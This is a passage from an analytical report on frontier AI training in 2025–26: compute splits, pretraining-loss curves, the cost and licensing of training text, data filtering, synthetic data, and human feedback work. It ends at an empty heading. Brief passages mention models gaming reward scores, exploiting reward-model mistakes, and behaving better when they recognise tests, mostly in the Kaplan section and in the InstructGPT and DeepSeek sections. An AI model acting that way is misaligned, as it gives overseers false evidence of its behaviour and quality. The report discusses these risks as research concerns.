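| Olmo 3 (32 billion parameters, reasoning) | 2025 | about 6% | Electricity |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2025 | over 10% | Cost |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | about 100% | Company's description |

Grok 4 is an outlier in its use of reinforcement learning. xAI said at the model's release in July 2025 that it had used its cluster of 200,000 GPUs to run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". The commenter on LessWrong was slightly more cautious, writing that reinforcement learning used almost as much compute as pretraining for Grok 4 and possibly for GPT-5.

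If xAI meant chip-hours, reinforcement learning could still account for much less than half of the FLOP. For example, if both stages used equal chip-hours, with utilisation of 35% in pretraining and 15% in reinforcement learning, pretraining would account for 70% of the FLOP and reinforcement learning for 30%. Epoch AI's estimates are compatible with this split but too rough to confirm it. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 used 70% as much FLOP as Grok 4, so if both models had the same amount of pretraining, the other 30% of Grok 4's FLOP went to later training.

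OpenAI also turned towards later training in 2025, partly because larger pretraining runs had become hard to justify. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's finding that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Continuing the growth in pretraining compute across earlier GPT models would have required a run of about 10^27 FLOP. According to Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, this would have occupied about half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months, when the company also needed them for experiments and for running ChatGPT. Josh You also believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

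Reinforcement learning was attractive because it started from such a small share. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the reinforcement learning for its MAI-Thinking-1 model to produce "log-linear" gains over many thousands of steps. This means that each equal improvement takes a fixed multiple of the training before it. Suppose the multiple is ten, and take the reference run, which cost $219 million on H100s at the October 2026 price. At equal utilisation, the extra cost of each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning is:

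- $20 million to go from 1% to 10% of the pretraining compute
- $197 million to go from 10% to 100%
- $2 billion to go from 100% to 1,000%

At the lower utilisation typical of reinforcement learning, the bills would be even higher. A developer can therefore make quick progress only briefly, while the share is small. The LessWrong commenter similarly predicted that catching up with pretraining would give a one-time boost and move the longer-term trend forward by less than a year.

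For most frontier models of 2026, outsiders don't know how compute was divided between pretraining and later training. Anthropic has said that most of its Claude models from that year took less than 10^26 FLOP. That limit reportedly covers post-training too, so reinforcement learning for those models also took less than 10^26 FLOP, but its share can't be calculated from this figure.

### OpenAI's loss curve and Pachocki's view

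The loss figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 cover base models only, so they leave out everything that later training adds. In OpenAI's post, Jakub Pachocki links different levels of loss to what the models could do:

| Base model | Loss on OpenAI's test | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | Productive use of chains of thought |
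| Later models | below 0.8 | Transformative results in cybersecurity and mathematics |

Pachocki argues that pretraining creates these abilities and that later training mostly draws them out. GPT-4, for example, could already make good use of a chain of thought, and this led OpenAI to develop the reinforcement learning that strengthened this ability in its reasoning models.

But the table alone is weak evidence for Pachocki's view. Many things improved between GPT-3.5 and the models of 2026, including post-training, and any of them could have contributed to the new abilities. The loss measures only the base model, whereas OpenAI's breakthroughs in mathematics came from finished systems that could reason at length.

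According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki expects more such abilities once the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. METR left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit. At the new rate, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with almost three years at the old rate.

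Steady growth in compute alone would have slowed progress. In the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues, both penalties shrink by a fixed percentage for each tenfold increase in compute, so the absolute improvement gets smaller. Starting from Chinchilla, ten times as much compute lowers the predicted loss by about 0.07, and the next tenfold increase lowers it by only about 0.05. An acceleration must therefore come from faster growth in compute, better methods or both, unless the measurement is wrong.

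One explanation is that OpenAI had fallen behind and then caught up. The pseudonymous LessWrong user gw notes in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that Greg Brockman described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw writes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during the previous two years, so by 2026 it had a backlog of better methods and enough chips for much larger runs. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, which leaves time for a large three-to-four-month run.

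The earlier loss figures fit this account. Most of the improvement before 2026 came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to o3 in April 2025, the loss fell only from about 0.91 to 0.902, although GPT-4.5 did better. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 averages about 0.04 a year over the whole period from March 2023 to November 2026, which is about twice the earlier trend rather than seven times.

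AI may also have helped OpenAI find better methods. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI says that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models, but attributes the steep fall in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute. That explanation is fairly credible, because Pachocki warns in his post that AI could soon speed up pretraining research, and giving AI more credit would have strengthened the warning.

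Part of the acceleration could also be an artefact of the test. OpenAI measures loss on a small set of its own code, and Toby Ord has objected that newer models train on more code than older ones did. The newer models could improve at predicting code without improving as much on other text.

Models with publicly available parameters provide some evidence against this. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured the loss of 19 such models on code, web text and a mixture of other data, all of it newer than the models' training data. Models that did well on one kind of text tended to do well on the others, and loss related to ability in much the same way whichever text was used. But Ivanov did not test OpenAI's models, so their curve might still look less steep on ordinary text.

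Anthropic's curve is another check because it comes from a different company with its own test data. According to 机器之心, an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 has a much lower loss than the models before it, and a clearly higher ability score than Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. Neither OpenAI's backlog nor its code dataset can explain a drop at Anthropic. However, one model does not establish a trend, and Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the two companies' curves can be compared in shape but not in height.

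The backlog of delayed improvements is the best-supported explanation for most of OpenAI's acceleration, with a smaller contribution from AI. If this is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas it should keep falling quickly in 2027 if AI is the main cause. Raschka would like to see the same curve plotted against training FLOP, which would help separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods.

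### Kaplan's reply: equal loss, unequal ability

In Anthropic's reply, Kaplan stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared the loss of several models with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. IT之家 reports these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score | Trained to reason at length |
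|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | No |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | Yes |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | No |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the more capable model.

Anthropic's models follow the same pattern over a smaller range. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.6 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

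These figures show that pretraining loss alone does not determine how capable a finished model is, though pretraining may still matter a good deal. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both lacked the long reasoning of o1 and o3, and GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o with a loss that was 0.028 lower. Some of those 10 points may come from better post-training, since GPT-4.5 was released nine months after GPT-4o.

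The gap between GPT-4o and o3 also reflects more than reinforcement learning. Reasoning models write much longer answers, so they use more computation per question. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more computation during use and written reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other. This makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. To isolate the effect of pretraining, OpenAI would have to give the base models of GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 the same later training and compare the results.

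### Does later training add ability or draw it out?

Kaplan and Pachocki agree on most of the facts. According to Mint, Pachocki says one weakness of loss as a measure is that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases ability without lowering perplexity. Kaplan accepts that stronger base models can do more reasoning internally, without writing it down, IT之家 reports. They disagree mainly about which stage to credit for a model's abilities, and the answer depends on what counts as having an ability.

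Suppose a base model solves a certain kind of problem in 1% of its attempts. Given 256 attempts, it has a 1 − 0.99^256 ≈ 92% chance of solving such a problem at least once. If reinforcement learning then raises its success rate to 90% on a single attempt, one could say that the model already had the ability, though a user who doesn't know which of the 256 answers is right would probably consider the ability new.

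Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University ran this kind of test in 2025. With one attempt per problem, models did better after reinforcement learning. With hundreds of attempts, the base models solved at least as many problems, which suggests that the training had mostly made good answers more frequent. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia then trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks. It solved some problems that the starting model never solved, even with many attempts. So reinforcement learning can extend what a model can do, at least when it continues for long enough.

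The distinction between drawing out an ability and adding one becomes less useful as tasks get longer, and eventually disappears. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes a 20-step task in about 1% of attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. With 100 steps, the weaker model would succeed about once in five billion attempts, so nobody could find the ability by sampling, even though the model usually gets each step right.

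Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) raises the possibility that the gains from reinforcement learning might soon run out if it only brings out abilities models already have. The gains seem to depend on what developers train for. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, but not on WeirdML V2, where models have only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions.

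Ivanov estimates how much of recent progress happened without better pretraining, using 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's ability score from its base model's loss and its release date. At equal loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. That is 52% of the rate for the best open models of the period, which improved by 13.3 points a year (95% confidence interval for the percentage: 35% to 75%).

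This suggests that pretraining and everything after it contributed roughly equally, but the remaining 48% is only a rough measure of pretraining's contribution. Developers of open models can also train on the answers of stronger models, which may raise ability without lowering the base model's loss. The study also leaves out the initial jump from ordinary models to reasoning models. In Kaplan's data, the gain from GPT-4o to o1 alone was more than 15 points.

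The division matters for Pachocki's proposal that companies agree not to go below a certain loss until they can monitor their models better. If Ivanov's estimate also holds for the largest companies, such a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. The effect would probably be smaller, because companies could move the computation they saved on pretraining to reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that they could use the wait to find better training methods.

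Kaplan worries that this shift could make models less safe. A badly designed score in reinforcement learning can teach a model to maximise the score instead of doing the task properly. IT之家 also cites Anthropic's automated tests, in which models with more pretraining behaved badly less often. The misalignment score was 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that models are also getting better at recognising tests, so the lower scores may partly reflect models behaving better when they know they are being tested.

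## Counting the human work in the training data

People wrote nearly all of the text used in pretraining, and developers have paid for very little of it. Choosing which text to keep takes far less human work than writing it, because software can apply a few hundred thousand judgements to billions of pages.

### How long 15 trillion tokens would take to write

The 15 trillion tokens that Apertus trained on are about 11.25 trillion words. Someone typing 30 words a minute would need:

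11.25 trillion ÷ 30 ÷ 60 = 6.25 billion hours

Writing the text at 30 words a minute would take about 3.1 million years of full-time work, at 2,000 hours a year, compared with 375,000 years to read it. That speed leaves no time to think, so original writing would take longer. At 500 words an hour, it would take 11 million years.

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, put a price on this work for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They estimate the replacement cost of each dataset, meaning what a developer would pay people to write the same amount of text from scratch. Their assumptions are deliberately low:

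- Writers produce 30 words a minute, with no research or editing.
- They earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries.
- All text costs the same, whether it is a forum post or a physics textbook.

Paying people to write the training text would cost $2.14 per 1,000 words, or $24 billion for the text behind Apertus. Kandpal and Raffel estimated training costs using Cottier and colleagues' method, and found that for every model the writing would have cost at least ten times as much as the training. They report about 300 times for GPT-4 and 6,000 times for DeepSeek-V3, although the second figure is above the range of 10 to 1,000 times given in their summary.

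The DeepSeek figure looks too high. V3's 14.8 trillion tokens are about 11.1 trillion words, which would cost $24 billion to write, or about 4,300 times the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported. Kandpal and Raffel may have counted every token as a whole word, since that gives 5,700 times. The $5.6 million also covers only the final training run. DeepSeek is thought to have spent $500 million or more on hardware, and the writing would cost less than 50 times that amount.

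The price per word, on the other hand, is almost certainly too low for good text. By this method, the 40 million words of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560, but the 15th edition cost $32 million before printing, nearly 400 times as much.

### Does a high replacement cost mean that developers owe the money?

Kandpal and Raffel think developers should pay the people who wrote their training data, but they also present two arguments against it. The first is that a software engineer who learns from a blog post about a programming language, and earns a promotion as a result, owes the blogger nothing, and a model also learns from what it reads and produces something new. The second is that compulsory payment could leave training to the richest companies. For three of the ten companies that Kandpal and Raffel checked, writing the data would have cost more than a year's revenue.

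Another problem with using replacement cost to set payments is that it charges each model's developer for the whole dataset, although many models train on the same web pages. If a hundred developers shared the $24 billion, each would pay $240 million, roughly what the reference run's computation costs. Most of the writers also had other reasons to write, and some had already earned a salary for it. A developer who had to pay by the word would probably train on much less text. The estimate is therefore weak evidence of what a fair payment would be, though it is good evidence of how much work the text contains.

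### What developers have paid

The largest known licences cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Quartz (2026) collected the reported prices:

| Seller | Buyer | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | over $250 million over five years |
| Reddit | Google | about $60 million a year |
| The New York Times | Amazon | $20 million to $25 million a year |
| Axel Springer | OpenAI | about $13 million a year |
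| Financial Times | OpenAI | $5 million to $10 million a year |
| Wiley (academic books and journals) | undisclosed | $23 million, then $21 million |

OpenAI's three deals in this table add up to about $70 million a year, while it spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. Meta has since agreed to pay News Corp up to $50 million a year for at least three years, and may train on its archives, according to The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-year AI deal with News Corp*.

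These payments go to companies, which may not pass them on. Reddit's users wrote their posts without pay. The company's stock market filing listed data contracts worth at least $203 million over two to three years, 404 Media reported. People who sell their own data through Vana, a start-up that pools it, typically get a few dollars, according to Quartz.

*AI Content Licensing Deals* (Media and the Machine, 2026) counted 91 public deals by June 2026 and quotes a former Meta dealmaker's guess that there are 50 to 100 private deals for each public one. Anthropic had announced none by that June. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the company first paid a news publisher, the Associated Press, in November 2026.

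Much of the newer licensing money pays for uses of content other than training. Media and the Machine reports that deals for live access or attribution rose from 2 in 2023 to 18 in 2025. Digiday's *A guide to Google's AI licensing programs for publishers* reports that one Google programme pays publishers when their pages contribute to an AI answer, with amounts ranging from less than $1,000 over several months to more than $1 million a year. Adding up all licence fees would therefore overstate what developers pay for training data.

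The largest single payment was Anthropic's $1.5 billion lawsuit settlement with authors and publishers, which a judge gave final approval in July 2026. That is about seven times the cost of the reference run's computation. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and AP (2026) reports that authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of them.

The settlement covered the downloading of pirated books, not training on them. An earlier ruling in the case had found that the training was fair use, which needs no permission under American copyright law, but that downloading the books from pirate libraries was not. Anthropic had also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them, which the court accepted, according to L.A. Times' *Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026). Under that ruling, a developer that wants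 to train on a book has to pay only for one copy and the scanning.

Even so, the settlement gives another price per word. If the average book has 70,000 words, Anthropic paid about 4 cents a word, 20 times Kandpal and Raffel's rate.

| Basis | Price per 1,000 words | Price of 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Typing at the median minimum wage | $2.14 | $24 billion |
| Anthropic's settlement | $43 | $480 billion |
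| *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, 15th edition | $800 | $9 trillion |

No developer could pay the higher prices for all of its text. The settlement covered about 45 billion tokens, or 0.3% of 15 trillion.

### Turning web pages into a training set

Most large text datasets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that has been growing since 2007. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team at Hugging Face turned 96 Common Crawl snapshots into 15 trillion tokens of English text.

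1. Extraction. The program pulls the main text out of each page's code. Common Crawl supplies ready-made text files, but these contain too many menus and standard notices, and a model trained on them did worse.
2. Basic filtering. A blocklist removes adult sites, a language detector keeps English, and simple rules remove pages that repeat themselves. This left 36 trillion tokens.
3. Removal of duplicates. This left 20 trillion.
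4. Further rules, such as dropping very short pages and those with placeholder text. This left 15 trillion.

To find pages that are nearly the same, the team used a method called MinHash. It gives each page 112 numbers, calculated so that two pages have the same number in a given place with probability *s*. Here *s* is the share of five-word sequences that the pages have in common, out of all those in either page. The program divides the numbers into 14 groups of eight, and treats two pages as duplicates if all eight numbers match in any group:

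chance of a match = 1 − (1 − s^8)^14

If two pages share 90% of their sequences, the program almost always matches them. The chance of a match falls to 77% when they share 75% of their sequences, and to 5% when they share 50%.

When the team removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots, only 4 trillion tokens remained, and a model trained on them was hardly better than one trained with the duplicates left in. In a snapshot from 2013, the tenth of the text that remained was worse than the text the program removed, with more adverts and lists of keywords. This was probably because good pages stay online and reappear in later snapshots, so the program deleted their older copies and kept the junk. The team then switched to removing duplicates only within each snapshot.

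FineWeb therefore still contains many copies of the same pages. The drop from 20 trillion to 4 trillion tokens suggests that only about a fifth of its text is distinct. If so, people wrote perhaps 3 trillion tokens of it. Writing them at 30 words a minute would take about 600,000 years instead of 3.1 million.

Selecting the text took very little human work by comparison. The paper has eight authors, who compared filters by training more than 70 small models on differently filtered text. This used about 80,000 H100-hours, which would cost about $220,000 at the October 2026 price.

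### How a few judgements sort trillions of tokens

Rules can remove broken pages, but they cannot tell a good explanation from a poor one. For FineWeb-Edu, a smaller dataset, Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. They then trained a small, fast model to imitate these ratings and used it to choose which pages of FineWeb to keep. If the average page has 1,000 tokens, FineWeb has about 33,000 pages for every page that Llama rated.

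*GneissWeb* (2025) reports that keeping only pages that scored at least 3 left 1.3 trillion tokens, while a threshold of 2 left 5.4 trillion. Models trained on the stricter selection did much better on tests of knowledge and reasoning. People chose the scale and wrote the instructions, but a model made the individual judgements.

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared many ways of filtering web text. They extracted 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and kept 3.8 trillion, or 1.6%. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens using this dataset answered 64% of the MMLU questions correctly. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% but took 6.6 times as much computation to train.

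The best filter in their tests was a simple program that looks at words and pairs of neighbouring words. It learns from a set of good examples and a set of ordinary web pages. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), some of the good examples were instructions and answers that a model had written, and others were the top-rated answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Reddit users' votes thus helped to select trillions of tokens, although the voters weren't judging training data.

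Models of the same size, given the same amount of training, scored between 35% and 44% on MMLU depending on how their training examples were filtered. Yet Li and colleagues found that people's direct judgements of quality had only limited value for picking good training data.

A filter can also learn to recognise something other than quality. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) trained one on the same kinds of examples and found that it gave well-written news articles almost no chance of being good. The good examples were mostly questions with answers, and the ordinary web text included news, so the filter had probably learned to recognise the question-and-answer format.

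Filtering may matter less as training runs grow. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl with five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of the text. Small models learned more from filtered text. Models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample if they trained for long enough. Large models even benefited from extra pages with their words shuffled.

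Mohri and colleagues scale this result up to the full 240 trillion tokens and estimate that unfiltered text would outperform filtered text at about 10^30 FLOP. That is 10,000 times the reference run, and a long extrapolation from models of at most 7 billion parameters. Until runs approach that size, a developer saves computation by filtering.

### Patel and Han's comparison of data and model design

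A developer can get more from the same computation by improving either the model or the data. Epoch AI has suggested that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) made the same case and proposed experiments to test it.

Patel and Han ran such an experiment in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe, which includes the network's design and training settings, and one public dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered selection from the whole web. They trained models using old recipes on new data and new recipes on old data, with between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP.

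A model's loss depends on the text it trains on, so Patel and Han compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. They measured each improvement by how much less computation it took to reach the same score. At 10^19 FLOP, the results were:

| Improvement from 2019 to 2025 | Efficiency gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 12.0 times | 1.51 times |
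| Better model recipe | 3.7 times | 1.24 times |
| Both together | about 15 times | 1.57 times |

Better data saved 3.24 times as much computation as better models. The two gains seem to overlap, since multiplying them would give a 44-fold saving instead of 15-fold. Patel and Han, however, describe the gains as mostly independent, because adding a fixed effect for the recipe and another for the dataset explains 88% of the variation in scores. That calculation used a smaller compute budget, 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, and only one training run for each combination of recipe and dataset.

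The choice of tests also favours some datasets. The Pile, a collection that includes patents, legal opinions, code and medical papers, did worse than the much smaller OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because such material helps little with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. By the same reasoning, programming tests would probably have ranked the datasets differently.

The experiment was also tiny. Its largest runs took about half as much computation as GPT-1, and a ten-millionth of the reference run. Patel and Han give several reasons why the result may not hold for large models:

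- A small model has little room, so it gains more from carefully chosen text. A large one can take in almost anything useful, as Mohri and colleagues also found.
- Strict filtering leaves so little text that a large model would have to train on it dozens of times, which works less well than using a bigger dataset of lower average quality.
- Many model improvements made large runs possible in the first place, by keeping training stable or by fitting longer texts into memory. These hardly matter at 10^19 FLOP.

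The last reason seems the most important. Nobody could have trained Grok 4 with the GPT-2 recipe just by spending more, so an efficiency gain of 3.7 times understates what better models contributed. The finding that data mattered more is fairly convincing for small models, but we can't infer from it how much data contributed at the frontier.

Patel and Han also note that most of their datasets are selected from the same source, Common Crawl. The 12-fold gain therefore came mainly from choosing better among existing pages, and such gains cannot continue forever. The experiment did not test the value of new human writing.

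### How much human text is left

Mohri and colleagues cite an estimate by Pablo Villalobos and others at Epoch AI that the internet holds 200 to 500 trillion tokens of text. Quartz reports 500 trillion words, which would be about 670 trillion tokens, and expects that total to grow by 50% by 2030. It also cites Epoch AI's projection, made with 80% confidence, that developers will use up all public human text between 2026 and 2032.

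When the text would run out depends on how quickly datasets grow. Kandpal and Raffel cite a doubling time of eight months. At that rate, datasets would grow from DeepSeek V4 Pro's 32 trillion tokens to 200–500 trillion in about two to three years. But Llama 3.1 used 15.6 trillion in 2024, so among these published models the latest doubling took nearly two years. At that slower pace, the text would last until the early 2030s. Companies that keep their datasets secret may already be using more text.

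Good text will run short sooner. Li and colleagues' selection has 3.8 trillion tokens, so using all of it four times would provide only about 15 trillion, less than half of what V4 Pro trained on. Their selection covers only English pages from before 2023, but it shows how much the supply of good text depends on where a developer sets the quality threshold.

### Training on the same text more than once

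Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that repeating text in training is almost as useful as adding new text for up to about four passes, after which the benefit shrinks. Developers have long repeated their best sources. GPT-3's training covered its Wikipedia text 3.4 times but its web pages less than once.

Repeating data works less well for mixture-of-experts models, which are now common, than for dense models. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, trained models with between 80 million and 1 billion active parameters, keeping the total number of tokens fixed while reducing the number of unique tokens. A small dense model could be trained on data repeated eight times with little harm. Mixture-of-experts models with the same number of active parameters began to perform worse at four repetitions, and by 32 they did worse than the dense model.

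This is probably because a mixture of experts has many more parameters in total, and so can memorise more. In the high-repetition runs, the loss on the training text fell towards zero while the loss on new text rose. Jha and colleagues also found that the router's assignment of tokens to experts settles early, so each expert keeps training on the same small part of the data.

Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, reduced the problem. With strong dropout, mixtures of experts beat dense models even after more than 64 repetitions, but nothing worked as well as new text. Adding fresh web pages also helped when the repeated data was scientific papers, but not when it was program code. These models were far smaller than frontier ones, so the number of safe repetitions may differ at full size.

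### How far synthetic text replaces human writing

Synthetic text is much cheaper than text written by people. At Kandpal and Raffel's rate, paying people to write 10 trillion tokens would cost $16 billion. A model with 100 billion active parameters could generate the same number for about $4 million at the October 2026 price, or several times that at low utilisation.

Developers train models on large amounts of model-generated text. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on 36 trillion tokens. Earlier Qwen models generated trillions of these tokens, in forms such as textbooks, questions with answers, and program code.

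Rewriting can also make good human text more useful for training. In a 2025 test for Kimi K2, Moonshot trained one model ten times on the same Wikipedia text and another once on each of ten rewritten versions. The first answered 23.8% of a set of short factual questions correctly, and the second answered 28.9%. Varied wording seems to help a model remember facts instead of sentences. For the full training run, Moonshot rewrote each source at most twice.

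Synthetic text works best alongside human writing. Feiyang Kang and colleagues at Meta found in 2025 that models learned no faster from rewritten web pages alone than from the originals. On large datasets, models trained on a mix of one-third rewritten and two-thirds original text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster. Training only on textbook-style synthetic text gave a higher loss in many subjects.

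Training only on a model's own output is riskier. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that if each generation of models trains on text from the one before, rare words and facts gradually disappear. Later work found that keeping the original human text in the training data largely prevents this.

When a model rewrites a page, it adds no facts beyond those already in the page or the model. Synthetic text can add something new when a program can check it, for example by running code or testing a proof, because the developer can discard whatever fails. Synthetic text is therefore a better substitute for human writing in mathematics and programming than in history or journalism, where someone has to find out what happened.

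Patel and Han consider it obvious that the large laboratories use synthetic data widely, but their experiment did not include any. Qwen3 and Kimi K2 show that synthetic data can add to a limited supply of human text, but not how much less human text a developer would then need. The leading American companies do not publish what share of their training text is synthetic, so outsiders cannot tell how much human writing it has replaced in the frontier models of 2026.

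## Counting the human work in feedback, expert tasks and engineering

Most of the people whose writing ends up in pretraining data never worked for an AI company. For post-training, developers need to pay people to write example answers, compare a model's answers, set problems in their own field, and build software in which models can practise. These workers produce far less text than pretraining uses, but each item costs far more.

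### What InstructGPT's 40 contractors did

InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, is a useful starting point because OpenAI reported the human work in detail. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe a team of about 40 contractors. OpenAI found them through the freelance site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI, and chose those who did well on a screening test. They did two main jobs:

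- For about 13,000 prompts, they wrote the answer that the model should give. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers.
- For about 33,000 prompts, they ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers from best to worst.

The contractors also wrote some of the prompts, because few customers gave GPT-3 direct instructions at first.

Ranking is an efficient use of a contractor's time. Putting four answers in order gives 6 pairwise comparisons and putting nine in order gives 36, so 33,000 rankings give about 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. If writing an example answer took 15 minutes and ranking a set of answers took 10, the two jobs together took about 8,750 hours, which forty people could do in five or six weeks.

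### How a reward model stretches a few judgements

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the model tries, and people cannot supply scores fast enough. OpenAI therefore trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict the contractors' preferences. It reads a prompt and an answer and produces one number. The difference between two answers' scores gives the probability that a person would prefer the first:

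probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 0.5, the reward model gives A an 82% chance of being preferred. If the contractor preferred A, the loss is −ln 0.82 ≈ 0.20. If the contractor preferred B, the loss is −ln 0.18 ≈ 1.70, and training moves the two scores closer together.

Once trained, the reward model can score answers that nobody has read. OpenAI took another 31,000 customer prompts, without any human labels, had InstructGPT write roughly 256,000 answers, and scored them all with the reward model. People rating them at two minutes each would have needed about 8,500 hours. Training would also have had to wait for each batch of ratings, because the model changes slightly between batches.

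In 85% of comparisons, people preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to the original GPT-3's. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

A reward model learns from people's rankings, so disagreement among those people limits how consistent it can be. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The reward model matched their choices in 72% of comparisons, and in 70% for contractors whose rankings it had not learned from. A model trained too long to raise its reward score can also learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates. To limit this, OpenAI subtracted a penalty from the score when InstructGPT drifted too far from the version trained on example answers.

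### Feedback from a model under written principles

In December 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model does much of the judging. People write a short list of principles, 16 in the original version. Training then has two stages:

1. The model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer in the light of one of the principles, and rewrites it. Anthropic trains the model on the rewritten answers.
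2. The model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. Its choices train a reward model, which then works as it did for InstructGPT.

The model made all of the roughly 183,000 comparisons of how harmless answers were, but people still made about 135,000 comparisons of how helpful answers were and wrote about 42,000 of the harmful requests. Writing 16 principles takes little time, but each one affects thousands of comparisons, so the people who choose them have more influence than any single labeller.

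Contractors were still working on Claude years later. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a spreadsheet from the labelling company Surge AI that became public in July 2025. It listed more than 120 websites that gig workers could use when writing prompts and answers for Claude, and more than 50 that they had to avoid. Anthropic said it had not known about the list. The leak does not show how many people did this work or how much they did.

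### Answers that a program can check

A developer can train a model on mathematics and programming without a reward model. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on problems with known solutions. A program compared the model's final answer with the correct one, or ran its code on a set of tests, and a second rule rewarded reasoning set out in the required format. DeepSeek avoided a reward model because R1-Zero might have learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. R1-Zero's success rate on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

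R1-Zero made more than five million attempts, and nobody labelled any of them. But people had written the problems, worked out the answers and designed the tests. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek had people help prepare readable examples for R1.

A faulty checker can spoil this kind of training by rejecting good answers. According to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of 500 programming problems, after examining 138 of them and finding serious faults in 59.4%. The fault rate for the whole set is probably lower, because OpenAI examined problems that models often failed. Still, software developers had screened every problem before the set was released, which suggests that reliable tests are hard to write.

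### Practice environments for agents

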